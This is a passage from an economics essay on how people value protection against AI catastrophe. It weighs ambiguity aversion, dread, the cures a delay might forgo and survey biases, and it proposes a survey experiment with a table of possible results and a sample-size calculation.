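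This result concerns imagined preferences, and the little evidence on real ones points the other way. Most people in the surveys by Schubert and colleagues didn't judge extinction uniquely bad, and participants in the shared-burden experiment paid slightly less when everyone faced the same loss. But that loss was €20 and didn't endanger the participants' families, so the experiment can't show how people value a loss that leaves no heirs and can't be recovered from.

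Growiec and Prettner also argue that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become more impatient and invest less in preventing it. If the yearly risk is 1%, humanity has a 74% chance of still existing in 30 years to benefit from a slow research programme, while at 3%, the chance is 40%. This matters much less for six months of tests. Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception when people believe that a measure will itself lower the danger.

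Dread may raise WTP too. Hammitt, in *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality Risk*, considers it plausible that VSL is larger for dangers that are dreaded, uncertain, catastrophic and ambiguous. Researchers surveying people in Taiwan about SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, found unusually high values and attributed them to the alarm at the time. The OECD found no such effect for Covid-19. For human-caused disasters such as nuclear accidents, perhaps the closest category to AI catastrophe, one version of its analysis put VSL $2 million higher than for deaths at work. The confidence interval ran from $4.5 million lower to $8.6 million higher, so these data can't rule out a large premium or a large discount.

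### Measures that may fail or hold back cures

People who answer a VSL survey are usually told how much a measure would reduce their risk, but nobody can promise a specific reduction from AI safety research. In theory, doubt about whether a measure works lowers WTP among people who dislike ambiguity, and it cancelled most of the directors' premium. The experiment in which people spent less on precautions against an ambiguous loss gives this only weak support, because it didn't make the precautions' effectiveness ambiguous.

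Insurance also costs only money, while delaying AI may deprive people of benefits they want. Suppose an AI system would halve death rates from the day of its release. For someone who otherwise has a 1% chance of dying this year, a six-month delay would forgo a 0.25 percentage point reduction in that risk, which is worth $25,000 to her at a VSL of $10 million. To make her safer overall, the delay would have to cut her risk of dying in a catastrophe by more than 0.25 points. For someone whose yearly chance of death is 5%, it would have to cut that risk by more than 1.25 points.

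Forgone benefits can therefore only lower willingness to pay for a delay, and they lower it far more for the old and sick. The size of the reduction depends on how much AI would help them, which is as hard to predict as the catastrophe. Patients would lose little from the company's six months of tests if rivals already sell similar models, but they could lose a lot from a pause across the whole industry. Better defences against cyberattacks would not deprive them of any cures.

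### Answers that cost nothing

People who offer $500 in a survey don't have to pay it, so economists often worry that stated values are too high. Evidence on ordinary dangers doesn't settle whether they are too high or too low. In the OECD analysis, surveys that asked people directly how much they would pay implied VSLs about $2.5 million lower than wage studies did. But a review of Canadian research cited by the OECD found survey values about twice as high as those from actual behaviour.

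Even experiments that pay real money can't include a real catastrophe. Manghi and Di Cagno ran a rare test of whether laboratory choices are related to views about actual catastrophes. They used imaginary bets of up to €10,000 to measure how strongly each participant reacted to a 5% chance of a loss, then asked them to rate real dangers. Participants who reacted more strongly tended to give higher ratings to fatal disease, nuclear war and serious accidents. For pandemics, the link could have been due to chance.

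The links were weak. By my calculation, the regressions imply correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 for the same ratings, and the two sets can't both be right. I'd take the result as a sign that laboratory attitudes are related to attitudes to catastrophe, but I wouldn't use it to predict what anyone would pay.

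### Directions and amounts

Known biases are the results most likely to carry over to AI catastrophe, because their causes don't depend much on the hazard. People who can't picture the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 won't find it easier when the subject is AI. Side-by-side comparisons will probably still draw attention to missing information, and frightening outcomes will still distract people from how likely they are. A pollster can reasonably expect these problems in a survey about AI and design the questions to reduce them.

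Dollar amounts carry over much less well. In 2012 the OECD recommended a value of a statistical life for its member countries that comes to $4.6 million after adjusting for inflation and growth. With new studies and methods, it now recommends $7.1 million. Its current value for the whole world is $2.7 million, less than a third of the American value. Someone valuing protection for all humanity therefore has to choose which population's value to use before considering any question about AI.

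The size of an ambiguity premium is even harder to transfer, because nobody knows how it changes with the stakes. In the smooth model, α measures the strength of a person's aversion to ambiguity on a scale where death is 0 and survival is 1. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $20 bet covers 1/500,000 of that scale. A person who is mildly averse in the laboratory might have an α of 1 on a scale from $0 to $20. Her α on the scale of life and death would then be 500,000, and she would act on the highest estimate she had heard of the probability of catastrophe. Someone with an α of 10 for life and death would show no detectable aversion over $20. Economists can assume that aversion weakens as stakes grow, but they can't work out how quickly from a $20 bet.

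### An experiment that would test the transfer

Researchers could directly measure how ambiguity affects people's votes on protection against AI catastrophe. They would ask a large sample of Americans to vote on a national programme that halves some danger over the next 50 years, paid for by a yearly tax. Each person would see one tax amount, perhaps $20, $100, $500 or $2,000, and vote for or against the programme. The share voting yes at each amount would give the willingness-to-pay (WTP) curve.

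Some people would read about an AI disaster that kills one American in ten, others about a pandemic that does the same, and others about car crashes. A 5% chance of either disaster gives each person a 0.5% chance of death, which is close to the risk from car crashes over 50 years, so the three hazards would be about equally likely to kill a given voter.

The description of the probability would also vary. For the disasters, one group would read that the chance is 5%, and another that experts agree it lies between 1% and 9%. A third would read that one expert team says 1% and another says 9%, and the fourth would get no number. For crashes, every figure would be a tenth as large. Everyone would state their own probability before reading the description and again after voting. Comparing the two answers would help show whether a group voted yes more often because it had become more pessimistic.

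For each hazard, an extra group would read a single probability one-tenth as high. If its members voted the same way as those who read the higher figure, probability would not be affecting their votes, and the other comparisons would be hard to interpret.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A range wins more yes votes than one number, and people's own probabilities don't differ | People pay a premium for ambiguity |
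| A range wins more yes votes, but people's own probabilities rise enough to explain it | Best guesses explain the votes without a premium |
| Conflicting experts win more votes than an agreed range | People react to disagreement, not only to imprecision |
| Ambiguity adds votes among people who think the danger unlikely and removes them among those who think it likely | The fourfold pattern holds for catastrophes |
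| Ambiguity has the same effect for AI, pandemics and crashes | Premiums from familiar dangers may transfer |
| Ambiguity matters for AI but not for crashes | Premiums from familiar dangers don't transfer |
| Ambiguity changes nothing for any hazard | There is no sign of a public premium for a government to add |

The groups would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups that are about evenly split, each needs about

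2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1² = 392 people.

The 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Twelve combinations of hazard and description need about 4,700 people, and the three extra groups need nearly 1,200 more. Each group has to be twice as large to test whether the effect of ambiguity differs by 10 points between AI and crashes. In a smaller study, finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the effects are the same.

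Two further changes would bring the vote closer to real policy. Researchers could tell half of the participants that the programme has an equal chance of removing the whole danger or doing nothing, instead of being certain to halve it. They could also tell some of those asked about AI that the programme would delay new medicines by a year. If support collapsed in that group, a government could learn from the original question's price what people would pay for extra safety research, but not whether they would accept a pause.
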